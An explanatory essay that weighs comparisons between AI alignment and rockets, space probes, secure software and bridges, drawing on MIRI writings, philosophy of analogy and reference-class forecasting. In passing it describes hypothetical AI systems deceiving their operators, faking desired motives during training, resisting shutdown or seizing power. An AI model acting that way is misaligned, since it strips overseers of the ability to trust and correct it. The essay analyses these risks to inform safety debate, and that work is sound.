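# Comparing AI to rockets, bridges, secure software and spacecraft: is failure the default without careful design?

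## Where the comparisons come from and what they claim

Writers on AI risk often compare advanced AI with engineered systems that are notoriously hard to get right, such as rockets, space probes, nuclear reactors and software that has to withstand attack. The comparisons rest on the claim that a complex system will do what its builders want only if someone works out how to make it do so and then does that work well, because good intentions and raw power are not enough.

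In a talk at Google, Nate Soares described a hypothetical box that accepts a description of any mathematical function and returns an input that makes the function's output extremely large. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to direct very capable AI. He could say how to use the box to produce a random catastrophe, but not how to do any good with it in the real world (Soares, 2017, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*). The box's owner has plenty of power and may have good intentions, but doesn't know how to write down a function that still describes something good when a machine pushes it to its extreme.

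"Failure as the default" here means that a system will not do what people want unless specific, competent work makes it do so. This conditional claim does not address how hard the work is, whether anyone will do it, or how much damage a failure would cause. Failure is the default for bridges too, because steel girders do not form a bridge without such work, yet almost all bridges stand. In ordinary English, "by default" can also express a forecast of what will happen if things go on as they are. A forecast about AI needs further premises about how much effort developers make and how well it works, and people who accept the conditional claim disagree widely about the forecast.

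### From a Moon rocket to a book

The rocket comparison came first, in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, posted on 31 December 2015. Soares asked readers to imagine a civilization that had learned to fly before it had calculus or celestial mechanics and now wanted to send people to the Moon. It has to keep the rocket in one piece, choose a landing site, and work out which path leads there. Soares treats the third task as separate from the other two and calls it rocket alignment. In the revised version of January 2016, he thanks Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, for the idea.

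Yudkowsky added comparisons in *AI Alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a talk at Stanford University in May 2016. He gave a slide each to rockets, space probes and cryptography, and advised researchers to treat their problem "like a cryptographic rocket probe". In a talk at Google a year later, Soares used rockets and space probes again, replaced cryptography with computer security, and presented each as a reason to expect difficulty. In 2018 MIRI published *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue set in a world where people have aircraft but cannot plot a course to the Moon.

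The comparisons reached general readers in 2025 with Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the online publication Lawfare, Kraus (2025) says the book's chapter on alignment uses space probes, nuclear reactors and cybersecurity. The reactor illustrates much of what the rocket used to illustrate. A chain reaction can escalate faster than its operators can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow. Yudkowsky returned to space probes in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which draws on two lost Mars missions (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability).

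People have objected to these comparisons from the start. One reader of the 2015 essay pointed out that rockets had existed since at least the tenth century, and likened MIRI's research to Chinese philosophers using what they knew about fire arrows to work on the safety of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Another commenter replied that the work was more like Chinese mathematicians studying calculus and gravity, which would have been difficult but feasible. Both were arguing about timing, because in 2015 nobody had a general-purpose AI system to examine. Developers now have many, and the debate has shifted to whether lessons from them will hold for much more capable systems.

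### Four claims that tend to run together

Under the shared claim lie four separate ones, about aim, stress, repair and search.

The aim claim is that how good a system is at reaching goals does not determine which goals it pursues, just as a rocket engine's thrust does not determine where the rocket lands. Yudkowsky's slides illustrate this with a robot that has to fill a cauldron. The robot scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and it picks the action with the highest expected score. The person who wants the cauldron filled also cares about other outcomes, such as a flooded workshop, which the slides value at −10, and a death, at −1000. The robot's score leaves these out, so they don't affect its choice. The robot also has no reason to stop at "probably full", because a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron scores higher than a 99.9% chance. Getting better at finding high-scoring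 actions does not add the missing terms, and it gives the robot more ways to flood the workshop.

The stress claim concerns how much a small fault matters. Rockets and airplanes depend on the same materials science and aerodynamics, yet a far larger share of rockets explode than of airplanes crash. Soares attributes the difference to rockets passing through a wider range of temperatures and pressures, doing so faster, and carrying more explosive material, all of which make a minor defect much more likely to destroy them. The supposed counterpart in AI is a system that has learned how its operators affect its success and how its own behaviour affects what they believe. A slight error in what such a system pursues can lead it to deceive them, while a simpler system with the same error could not, because it has no model of its operators.

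Engineers can repair a space probe's software after launch, but only while its antenna, its receiver and the code that installs updates all work. On this view, the makers of an AI system more capable than themselves can likewise correct it in operation only if the parts that allow correction already function, so those parts have to work at first use.

The search claim starts from a program with a dozen weaknesses, none of them serious in normal use. An intelligent attacker may find all twelve and chain them into a break-in that would never have happened by accident. Soares applied this to AI in 2017, arguing that a system that searches a very large space of possible actions will tend to arrive at strange and extreme ones its designers had not imagined, because a score is often highest at an extreme. He expressly did not mean that the AI would be the attacker. By 2025 the comparison had become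 more literal. In Kraus's account of the book, safeguards have to hold against an intelligent adversary, which could be the superintelligence itself.

Only the claim about aim amounts to failure as the default. The other three concern how good the work has to be. Yudkowsky separated these issues in MIRI's transcript of *AI Alignment*. He answered why alignment is necessary by saying that AI systems are "not going to be aligned automatically", and discussed rockets, probes and cryptography under a different question, why alignment is hard. Proof that developers can repair AI systems after release would remove one reason for extreme caution, but it would not change the question of aim. A system that is hard to aim but easy to correct might only delay its makers.

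Bridges serve a different purpose in the comparisons, as an example of established methods preventing the default outcome, failure, so regularly that the public hardly thinks about it. The designers of a bridge know fairly well what traffic, wind and weight it will face. These loads are recorded in a specification, an exact statement of what the bridge must do and under which conditions. The designers then add a safety margin by making the bridge stronger than the loads require.

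| Comparison | Claim | In the familiar case | Carried over to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket bound for the Moon | Aim | Thrust does not choose a destination | Capability does not settle what a system pursues |
| Rocket set beside an airplane | Stress | Extreme conditions turn small faults into explosions | Small errors do more harm in more capable systems |
| Space probe | No repair after launch | Engineers can fix a probe only while its update system works | Developers can correct a system only while it allows correction |
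| Secure software | Search for flaws | Attackers combine faults that ordinary users never meet | Powerful search reaches cases that nobody planned for |
| Bridge | Known loads and margins | Designers know the loads and add spare strength | Disputed: whether anyone can state the "loads" on an AI system in advance |

Some researchers want AI development to become more like bridge engineering. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls for systems that are safe by construction and for a field that resembles aviation and nuclear power. Russell treats nuclear power as a model of discipline, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares use the reactor as a warning. The two uses are compatible, since an industry may have learned discipline because small errors with its machines can be disastrous, but it helps to check which one an author means.

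### How developers make an AI model, and what alignment means

A large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots and software agents, begins as billions of numbers in a fixed mathematical arrangement. During pretraining, a program gives the model text, mostly written by people, and has it predict each next fragment. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. Kraus says this takes months and covers trillions of words. The finished numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves, but nobody can work out that behaviour by reading them the way a programmer reads code.

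Pretraining produces a model that is very good at continuing text. Given a question, it may answer or add five more questions, because people write both kinds of page. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good responses, then have it generate responses and strengthen the tendencies behind the better ones. Human raters may score the responses, or another model may compare them with written principles. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the result directly. Developers write a lot of text during this process, such as instructions, principles and scoring rules, but no line of the finished model specifies what it should pursue.

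Testing follows training and usually overlaps with it. The developer, and sometimes outside evaluators, measure what the model can do, try to provoke harmful behaviour, and check whether it behaves differently when nobody seems to be watching. They can try only a fraction of the situations that users will create, so their results are useful to the extent that behaviour learned in some situations carries over to others, which researchers call generalization. A systematic difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use is called a distribution shift.

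A company may run a released model on its own computers, where it can monitor use, change the model or withdraw it. Or it may publish the weights for anyone to download, and then it cannot recall the copies. Either way, developers draw on what went wrong with one version when they work on the next.

In its plainest sense, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the lack of it. The sources of the comparisons define alignment more specifically. In 2016, Soares described the subject as how anyone could, even in principle, point a powerful AI system at one chosen goal. *Resources for Chapter 10*, on the book's companion website, describes aligning a superintelligence as getting useful work from it reliably and without a catastrophe. Neither definition covers choosing a worthy goal, which the 2015 essay had placed under target selection,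 so an aligned system can serve a bad purpose. Errors can also come from a lack of ability rather than misalignment, as when a model tries to add two numbers and gets the sum wrong.

Unlike the cauldron robot, a trained model has no explicit score that a programmer could inspect and correct, so the aim claim needs a different form. Soares gave one in 2017. Natural selection favoured a single result, the spread of genes, but it produced people who value love, justice and good food for their own sake and who use birth control. By analogy, training that rewards one result may produce a system whose goals fit that result closely in training but depart from it when circumstances change or new options open up. In this form, the claim is that good behaviour in training does not establish what a system will pursue elsewhere. Kraus doubts that evolution is a good guide here, because no engineer could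 pause it, check its progress, introduce test cases and make changes.

### Two features said to spoil the comparisons

Critics of the comparisons point mainly to two features of current AI development. The first is training on human data. Rocket fuel contains no information about the Moon's position, but the text used to train a language model contains a lot of information about what people ask for, forbid, praise and regret. The model learns this in the same process that makes it capable. If some of it shapes what the model pursues, as well as what it knows, then training provides part of the intended aim along with the capabilities, and developers start much closer to their target than a rocket engineer without celestial mechanics would. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, rejects the engineering parallels more generally, arguing that machine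 learning is unlike both rocketry and computer security.

The other feature is iterated deployment, in which developers release successive versions and use the failures of each to improve the next. A space agency may get one attempt at a given mission, while an AI company can watch a model in use, find where it behaves badly and train a better one. Kraus adds that developers can use current AI systems to help make their successors safer, and repeat this with each generation.

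The objection about training on human data challenges the aim claim, and the one about iterated deployment mainly challenges the repair claim. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that what developers learn from earlier versions will be enough at the first critical try, which is the first time an AI system could cause an irreversible catastrophe if it behaved badly. Their reason is that all the earlier lessons come from systems that could not cause one.

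## What an argument by analogy can establish

Unlike rockets, AI systems learn from human writing, and developers can improve them through successive public releases, which isn't possible with a lost space probe. Any two things differ in some way, so whether these differences weaken the comparison depends on what it is used to prove.

An argument by analogy starts with a familiar case, the source, that has certain features (F) and a certain outcome (G). The disputed case, the target, also has F, so the target probably has G too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way for life on other planets. They orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and several have moons. The Earth has living things, so Reid thought it "not unreasonable" that the other planets might too.

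Reid's conclusion could be false even if everything he observed is true. The philosopher Paul Bartha writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) that nobody has found an acceptable rule for separating good arguments of this form from bad ones. In a later article, Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogy has no universal logic. For Norton, whether each argument succeeds depends on particular facts about the two things compared. Even without a general rule, philosophers have worked out which facts to look for.

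### Why counting likenesses fails

Counting shared properties is an unreliable way to judge an analogy, because nobody can say how many properties a thing has. John Stuart Mill proposed roughly this method in 1843, suggesting that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, there is a 0.9 probability that they agree in some further one. But "complex" could count as one likeness between a rocket and an AI model, or as four if someone lists the many parts, interactions, builders and ways to go wrong. People also choose which likenesses or differences to list based on the conclusion they want to support.

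Some similarities don't support an argument by analogy, however many of them there are. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "is the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect lines of the same length to do so.

A similarity between two cases can even count against the conclusion of an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. But because cold hinders life, ancient Mars is the better candidate for having had it.

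In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse argued that an analogy supports a conclusion only if the shared features are causally connected to the outcome in the source, and there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. The argument also fails if someone has shown that the target lacks something essential to that connection. For example, physicists learned a great deal about heat by treating it as a flowing fluid. But the theory of fluid flow depends on the fluid being conserved, and heat turned out not to be, so the analogy fails Hesse's test.

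Her conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Metal points attracted laboratory electricity, and Franklin guessed that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to this one, but he was right. Still, he did not treat the list as proof, and ended it with "Let the experiment be made."

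Bartha's own account keeps the core of Hesse's but loosens it into two tests. First, the source must have a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome, whether a cause, a mathematical proof or something else. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it. For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The extra dimension is a fundamental difference, but it would matter only if the proof about rectangles relied on something with no counterpart in three dimensions.

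A difference between AI and a rocket can be decisive for one argument and irrelevant to another. Training on human text, for example, is directly relevant to whether a capable system lacks the intended aim, but not to whether engineers can reach a machine to repair it.

### A weak version and a stronger one

The argument "rockets explode, AI systems are complex like rockets, so AI will fail" fails the first test, because complexity is not what makes rockets explode. Airliners are extremely complex but rarely crash, and a simple pressure cooker can blow up. When Soares explained why rockets explode more often than airplanes crash, he cited extreme conditions and explosive material. The argument also shifts from exploding to failing in general, so the conclusion would not follow even from a true premise about explosions.

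The claim that "systems that cannot be repaired after launch need assurance beforehand" rests on a specific mechanism. When engineers find a fault in a machine on the ground, they can fix it, and they lose some time and money for having missed it earlier. Once the machine is out of reach, the fault stays for as long as the machine runs, so the builders have to find every fault that could ruin the mission before launch. This reasoning does not depend on fuel or a vacuum, so it applies to anything its makers cannot get back to. Whether this is true of an AI system is a question of fact, and the answer differs between a model that a company runs itself and one whose weights it has published.

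The second argument also has a weaker conclusion. It implies that some AI systems need more work before release, but not that they will fail.

The source of an analogy matters less once someone has stated the mechanism. If everything with F has G, and AI has F, then AI has G, and the argument doesn't need to mention space probes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the same point about Aristotle's version of the argument. The probes still provide evidence that the general rule is true, and that competent teams with large budgets can fail in the way it describes.

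In the 1980s, Stuart Russell and Todd Davies showed that an analogy can be logically valid if people know which factors determine the outcome. For example, if a used car's value to a given buyer depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history, then two cars that match on all six have the same value to that buyer. No one has a list like that for whether an AI system will behave well, so comparisons with machines cannot provide this kind of certainty. Medical researchers are in a similar position when they test drugs on animals, since they run the tests partly to catch effects that no theory predicted.

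### Illustration, counterexample and probability

People use analogies for at least three purposes, which demand very different amounts of likeness.

An illustration helps someone grasp an idea. For example, imagining a rocket with a powerful engine and no plotted course makes it easy to see that thrust and direction are separate problems. The comparison only has to fit AI in that respect, and it isn't evidence that AI developers have a problem with direction.

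A counterexample refutes a general claim with a single case. One Mars probe lost to a small mistake by a good team refutes the claim that a good enough team never loses a machine that way. The probe does not have to resemble an AI system, because the claim covers all machines. Critics of the AI comparisons can likewise cite the safety of airliners to refute the claim that people cannot make a fast, heavy machine full of fuel safe. But a counterexample proves only that something can happen. One lost probe does not refute the weaker claim that good teams *usually* avoid such mistakes.

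An analogy that passes Bartha's two tests shows that an idea deserves investigation, but showing how likely the idea is to be true requires much more. Charles Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree". He put more weight on whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts.

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology show that an analogy can be useful even when the things compared are not much alike. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of them use the analogy for vocabulary, for warnings, or to make ambitious proposals thinkable. One warning comes from the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. On one account in the review, the Soviet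 Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance, so rivals may also reject AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. This lesson depends on distrust between states, which can also arise over AI, even though a language model has little in common with a bomb.

Differences matter more when someone wants to copy a policy. Several works in Hatz's review propose controlling advanced computer chips the way governments control uranium. Chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, which favours the idea. But they are not radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect. Releasing a trained model's weights also spreads a dangerous capability in a way that has no direct nuclear parallel.

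In *Against Most, but Not All, AI Risk Analogies* (2024), Matthew Barnett accepts analogies that help explain a concept, but objects when writers offer them as arguments or readers take them that way. He argues that a vivid picture then takes the place of a credible model of AI, which nobody has. AI seems obviously dangerous when compared to an alien species and manageable when compared to a child whom people bring up, but neither comparison contains any evidence about what training does to a model.

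Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that an analogy should be judged by the specific point it makes. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier made a related argument in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*. He argued that a similarity's usefulness depends on the purpose, and that no similarity is deep or superficial in itself. A hammer's texture and colour, for example, don't affect how hard it is to carry, but they matter to someone choosing wall art.

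Byrnes is right about the standard, but it defends a comparison only when the writer has stated the comparison's point. Writers who compare AI to engineering projects often leave the point unstated, and Barnett's complaint fits those cases well. "Like a rocket" can mean that capability does not supply a goal, that small errors destroy the machine, or that AI will probably end in disaster, and an audience that accepts the first claim may come to believe the last.

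### Which past cases should count?

To estimate a probability from past cases, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of earlier events similar enough that their frequency helps predict the next one. Car insurers have good reference classes because they can look at accidents among drivers in the same city, then narrow the group by age or type of car. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that changing the group might shift the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

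Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class chosen. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and usually treat it as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability also face versions of it.

For advanced AI, the choice of comparison makes an enormous difference. Rockets still fail fairly often, while airliners hardly ever crash. Steam engines became safer after many boilers had burst, and most children turn out reasonably well even though their parents have no theory of how to ensure it. These records also measure different things. An airline can divide crashes by flights, but there is no agreed denominator for AI, which could be models, companies, years or individual answers.

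Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried to find out what different classes imply about superhuman AI. The table gives four of them.

| Reference class | What Freitas Groff estimated | Lowest and highest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that die out because of it | 0 to 67% |
| Recognized threats such as asteroids and engineered disease | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% |
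| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that such an invention causes human extinction | 0.61% to 6.33% |
| Cars, medicines and other products | Share with a serious defect | About 2 in 10 billion to 58.5% |

The estimated risk from a new invention depends heavily on which earlier inventions are put in the same class. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the estimate has to come from a starting assumption about events that have never happened. The assumption used here gives the next invention a 0.5/(*n* + 1) chance of wiping out humanity after *n* earlier ones that did not. Using the same history, someone who counts seven earlier inventions as threatening gets about 6%, and someone who counts eighty-one gets about 0.6%.

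Freitas Groff combined the classes in various ways and estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. He took this as a reason for concern that does not rest on speculation, but noted that most of the classes do not support a chance of doom above one half. He called the exercise rough and encouraged people to adjust the results.

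The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in *Reference Class Forecasting: An Origin Story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023), suggested trying more than one reference class. The forecast is probably about right if the answers agree, but it needs more thought if they don't, and clearly does if they differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that extinction from AI has a usable reference class. They argue that we can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that past breakthroughs and catastrophes can offer qualitative insight, but object to numerical estimates of the risk, especially when a government relies on them to justify costly restrictions. Without a reference class, nobody can derive a reassuringly low estimate from history either.

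Yudkowsky reached a similar view of reference classes long before the book. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he described how people with different expectations of AI could each explain the outcome afterwards by naming a suitable precedent. A sudden takeoff would resemble the origin of life, and a broad economic acceleration would resemble the invention of agriculture. He called this "reference class tennis" and said he would mostly "decline to reason by analogy" and reason about causes instead. His use of rockets and space probes is consistent with this position if they illustrate a causal claim, but the position rules out using their failure rate to forecast what AI will do.

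### The complaint that "AI is different"

Rejecting every precedent is also risky. The 2026 essay *But AI is different* objects that people worried about AI set history aside whenever it is reassuring. If earlier technologies turned out well, they reply that superintelligence is unlike any of them. If a practical obstacle slowed earlier technologies, they reply that enough intelligence will find a way around it. Because nobody has specified the future system in detail, they can say it differs from any precedent in whatever way their argument requires, so no observation could count against the worry. The essay adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with the records in front of them, so people should expect even less from armchair predictions about a machine that does not exist yet.

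The charge has force against anyone who cites exploding rockets as a warning but dismisses airliners because AI is unlike any earlier machine. If AI is too new to compare usefully with airliners, the same is true of rockets, unless there is some further reason to prefer one comparison.

*The technology bucket error* argues that "all tech" is not a valid reference class because technology is not one thing, and that a good average record is weak evidence about a particular invention. *AI is not normal technology* makes a narrower argument against Narayanan and Kapoor, that a technology can arrive gradually and still differ in kind from what came before. One reader of the 2026 essay argued that the spread of electricity and the internet may be a good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI, but is a poor guide to whether AI will be able to do all human intellectual work, because AI has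 a clear mechanism for doing so and electricity never did.

The reply "AI is different" can be sound, but only if the speaker says which difference matters and how it changes the outcome. Otherwise it is as empty as "AI is complex, like a rocket". Each engineering comparison depends on whether the mechanism that causes failure in the engineering case is also present in AI. People who draw the comparison have to identify that mechanism and show that AI has it, and people who reject the comparison have to show what is missing or what blocks the mechanism.

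## Rockets: reaching space is not the same as reaching the Moon

The rocket comparison rests on the difference between knowing how to get a heavy vehicle off the ground and knowing how to plot its path to a particular place. MIRI's 2018 dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, gives the fullest account of this difference. Some readers found it hard to follow because the character who is right lives before the discoveries that would let her explain why she is right.

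### A cannonball that never lands

The dialogue's world has Google, a US government and good aircraft, but no calculus and no theory of gravity. Alfonso, a sceptic, believes that the Sun circles the Earth. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares MIRI's initials. News articles warn that evil spirits might possess "spaceplanes" and turn them on their engineers. Beth worries instead that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not get there, no matter who launches it, because nobody knows how to aim a rocket at anything in the sky.

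Alfonso suggests that the pilot could keep the Moon in view and steer, that engineers could add fins, or that the crew could aim for where the Moon will be when they arrive. Beth asks him to sketch the path that even a simplified rocket would take. He answers that it goes from the Earth to the Moon, and that wind and limited fuel rule out anything more exact. Beth objects that nobody can improve a plan this vague, because nobody can find the mistake in it.

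The work of Beth's institute looks irrelevant to him. The institute is trying to work out the angle and speed at which a cannon would have to fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Beth knows that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. She chose the problem because people already have mathematics for cannons, and because anyone who could plot a course to a soft landing on the Moon could easily solve it. She is alarmed that nobody can. Another project adds up large numbers of tiny arrows, which a modern reader will recognize as the beginnings of calculus.

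Alfonso suspects Beth of wanting mathematical certainty. She replies that she wants to get past "an approximately 0% chance" of success, where she thinks everyone stands, not to raise the chance from 99% to 100%. She also gives roughly 0% to any plan that merely sounds plausible and that nobody has refuted. She might give 85%, under the best conditions, to a plan that everyone thoroughly understands.

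The dialogue does not explain what each element stands for, but Soares's 2015 essay and MIRI's research at the time make most of the meanings clear.

| In the dialogue | In AI research |
|---|---|
| Evil spirits that possess spaceplanes | Popular stories about AI turning malicious |
| Fins that steady a craft in high wind | Safety engineering for existing kinds of system |
| A detailed map of the Moon | A detailed account of what people value |
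| Pointing the nose at the Moon | Giving a system a goal that sounds right and expecting the intended result |
| A cannonball that circles the Earth forever | "Tiling agents", which keep their goals when they build a successor |
| Adding up tiny arrows | Logical uncertainty, or reasoning about mathematical facts that one has not had time to work out |
| Fins that stop working at great height | Methods of correction that stop working on more capable systems |

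*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes a problem for an AI system that acts only when it can prove that an action serves its goal. Suppose the system is about to replace itself with a successor that follows the same rule. Before approving the successor, it has to establish that whatever the successor proves will be true. If both use the same system of logic, the first has to trust that logic's proofs in general. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out, because a consistent system can prove "if this statement has a proof here, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. So the AI can approve only a successor that reasons in a weaker logic, and that successor's own successor must use a weaker one still.

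The comparison with the cannonball relies partly on wordplay. A rocket can reach the Moon without ever returning to the same position, but a system that rewrites itself cannot keep working as intended unless its goals stay the same.

Logical uncertainty corresponds more closely to calculus. Standard theories of rational agents assume that an agent instantly knows everything that follows from what it already knows, which no real computer does. Soares wanted researchers to be able to describe realistic reasoners at all, just as calculus lets people describe a curved path when their existing tools cover only straight ones. He did not expect some future AI to fail because it handled logical uncertainty badly.

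Soares also proposed testing progress by asking whether people could program an immensely powerful computer to reliably pursue one simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. The computer would have internet access, an automated factory and plenty of money. If people could do this, he thought, a large share of alignment research would be complete. He compared the test to asking whether anyone could hit the Moon if fuel and wind were no concern.

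### The numbers

Newton's physics solves Beth's problem in a few lines. With no air, a ball fired horizontally at speed *v* falls a distance of ½*gt*² in *t* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Meanwhile it has travelled a distance *vt*, and over that distance the surface of an Earth with radius *R* curves away by about (*vt*)²/2*R*. If the two amounts are equal, the ball never gets any closer to the ground. Setting them equal and cancelling *t* gives

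*v* = √(*gR*).

With *g* at 9.8 metres per second squared and *R* at 6,370 km, the speed is about 7.9 km/s. The ball falls 4.9 metres in the first second, and the ground drops away by the same distance. One trip around the Earth takes about 84 minutes.

A ball needs a launch speed of about 11 km/s to climb as far as the Moon, which is 384,000 km away and orbits at about 1 km/s. During a three-day flight, the Moon travels about 265,000 km, or 76 times its diameter. A crew that aimed at the Moon's position on launch day would arrive in empty space.

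Alfonso's idea of aiming ahead also fails without a theory of gravity. At a steady 11 km/s the trip would take less than ten hours, and the Moon would move about ten diameters in that time, so he would aim ten diameters ahead. But the Earth's gravity slows the rocket all the way up, so the flight takes days, and it also bends the rocket's path. The margin for error is also small. On the slowest path that just reaches the Moon's distance, an error of one metre per second in the launch speed moves the far end of the path by about 4,200 km, more than the width of the Moon. In January 1959 the Soviet probe Luna 1 was supposed to hit the Moon but missed by about 6,000 km because of an error in the timing of an engine burn, even though its engineers had all of Newton's theory.

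The physics also partly supports Alfonso's view. For a rocket already in low Earth orbit, a simple rule nearly works: wait until the Moon rises over the horizon, point at it and fire. At that moment the Moon lies roughly in the direction of travel, and a forward push raises the far side of the orbit to where the Moon will be some days later. Pilots with enough fuel and rockets could find this rule, and how long to fire, by trial and error without understanding why it worked.

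### Three premises

Stripped of its characters, the argument goes like this:

1. The intended outcome is a small part of what could happen.
2. Making a system more powerful does not select that part.
3. Selecting it takes a theory that nobody has yet.

So a system that is powerful enough to get somewhere will get to the wrong place, unless someone develops the theory.

The dialogue is an illustration, so it cannot show that these premises are true of AI. Readers know that Beth is right because they have heard of Newton, but nobody has comparable knowledge about AI.

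The second premise has the most support. MIRI itself began by denying it. MIRI's *Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) says that Yudkowsky and two others founded the organization in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and the organization turned to alignment around 2003.

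Some critics mostly accept the premise. Its philosophical version, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The blogger segyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, finds the thesis roughly correct but adds that intelligence and goals are at least slightly related in some cases. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, though, and developers need to know which ones their methods tend to produce. If training on human writing supplies some of a model's goals, the premise can be true of intelligence in general and still mislead people about language models.

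#### How small is the target?

The Moon covers about one part in 200,000 of the sky, so a rocket fired in a random direction would almost certainly miss it. But an outcome that makes up a small share of the possibilities can still be likely if the process that produces it favours it. Grammatical sentences are a tiny fraction of all possible strings of letters, yet language models produce them easily because training selects for them. The first premise therefore gives the argument little support by itself, but it matters if nothing in the development of AI favours the intended outcome.

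The size of the target also depends on what people want the system to do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two jobs in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. One is to shape the whole future without ever accepting correction. The target for that job is tiny because, as Carlsmith grants, a slightly wrong set of long-term aims, pursued with enormous power, could leave a future with almost nothing people value.

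The other job is to follow instructions safely, which includes turning down opportunities to deceive people, resist being shut off or seize power. A system could do this for strange, inhuman reasons, as long as it did so in the dangerous situations it actually met. Carlsmith compares such a system to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they are fooled by specially altered pictures that would not fool a person. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) sets a similar target, "robust reasonable compliance" rather than love of humanity.

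Carlsmith says Yudkowsky and Soares agree that building a system that accepts correction is the better goal for now, but they expect attempts to do so to fail too. The diamond test helps explain why. Making diamond involves no human ethics, yet Soares thought nobody knew how to get a powerful system to pursue it reliably. If he was right, choosing a goal with more room for error solves only part of the problem, because developers also need some control over which goal the system pursues.

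Carlsmith accepts much of this. A system might find a harmful plan that breaks none of the rules it cares about, or pretend during training to have the motives its developers want. Its good behaviour also has to carry over to new situations, including the first one in which a failure would be disastrous. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives to refuse power, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work. His argument rebuts the claim that an AI's values must be exactly right, but it does not show that the remaining requirements are easy to meet.

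#### Does the theory have to exist first?

Practice often comes before theory. Steam engines pumped water for more than a century before physicists worked out the theory of heat. AI developers now work in a similar way. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes the standard parts of AI agents, such as memory stores and loops for using software tools, as products of trial and error rather than principled design.

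The dialogue begins the same way, with vehicles that fly but no theory of where they will go. The disagreement is over whether trial and error can produce accurate aim as well as power. In principle it could. A space programme might record the Moon's position, the thrust and the result of each launch, then fit a curve to the data. Approximate rules are often good enough. But the method needs many launches, misses that do little damage, and conditions near the Moon that resemble those in which the programme gathered its data. Soares imagines people on a planet under permanent cloud who understand motion on the ground well but don't know that the same laws hold in space.

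Theory also depends on observation. Newton relied on generations of measurements of the planets and the Moon. Alignment researchers had nothing comparable in 2015, which is one reason they studied idealized problems analogous to Newton's cannonball. They now have comparable evidence, so someone who accepts the third premise has more reason to study real models and less reason to treat mathematics and experiment as competing approaches.

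Soares did not demand a complete theory. He said it would be silly to halt a space programme until physicists had unified general relativity with quantum mechanics, and landing on the Moon does not require general relativity at all. But people know that Newton's theory is enough only because they have made the trip, and nobody can say what theory would be enough for AI.

Beth's "0%" is the weakest part of the argument. She holds that a plan works only if someone can reason rigorously about why it should. Carlsmith points out that fairly basic training methods have produced assistants whose good behaviour carries over reasonably well, though not perfectly, to situations they weren't trained on. Developers cannot rigorously explain why this happens. So her rule is false for current systems, unless their good behaviour does not count as reaching the Moon.

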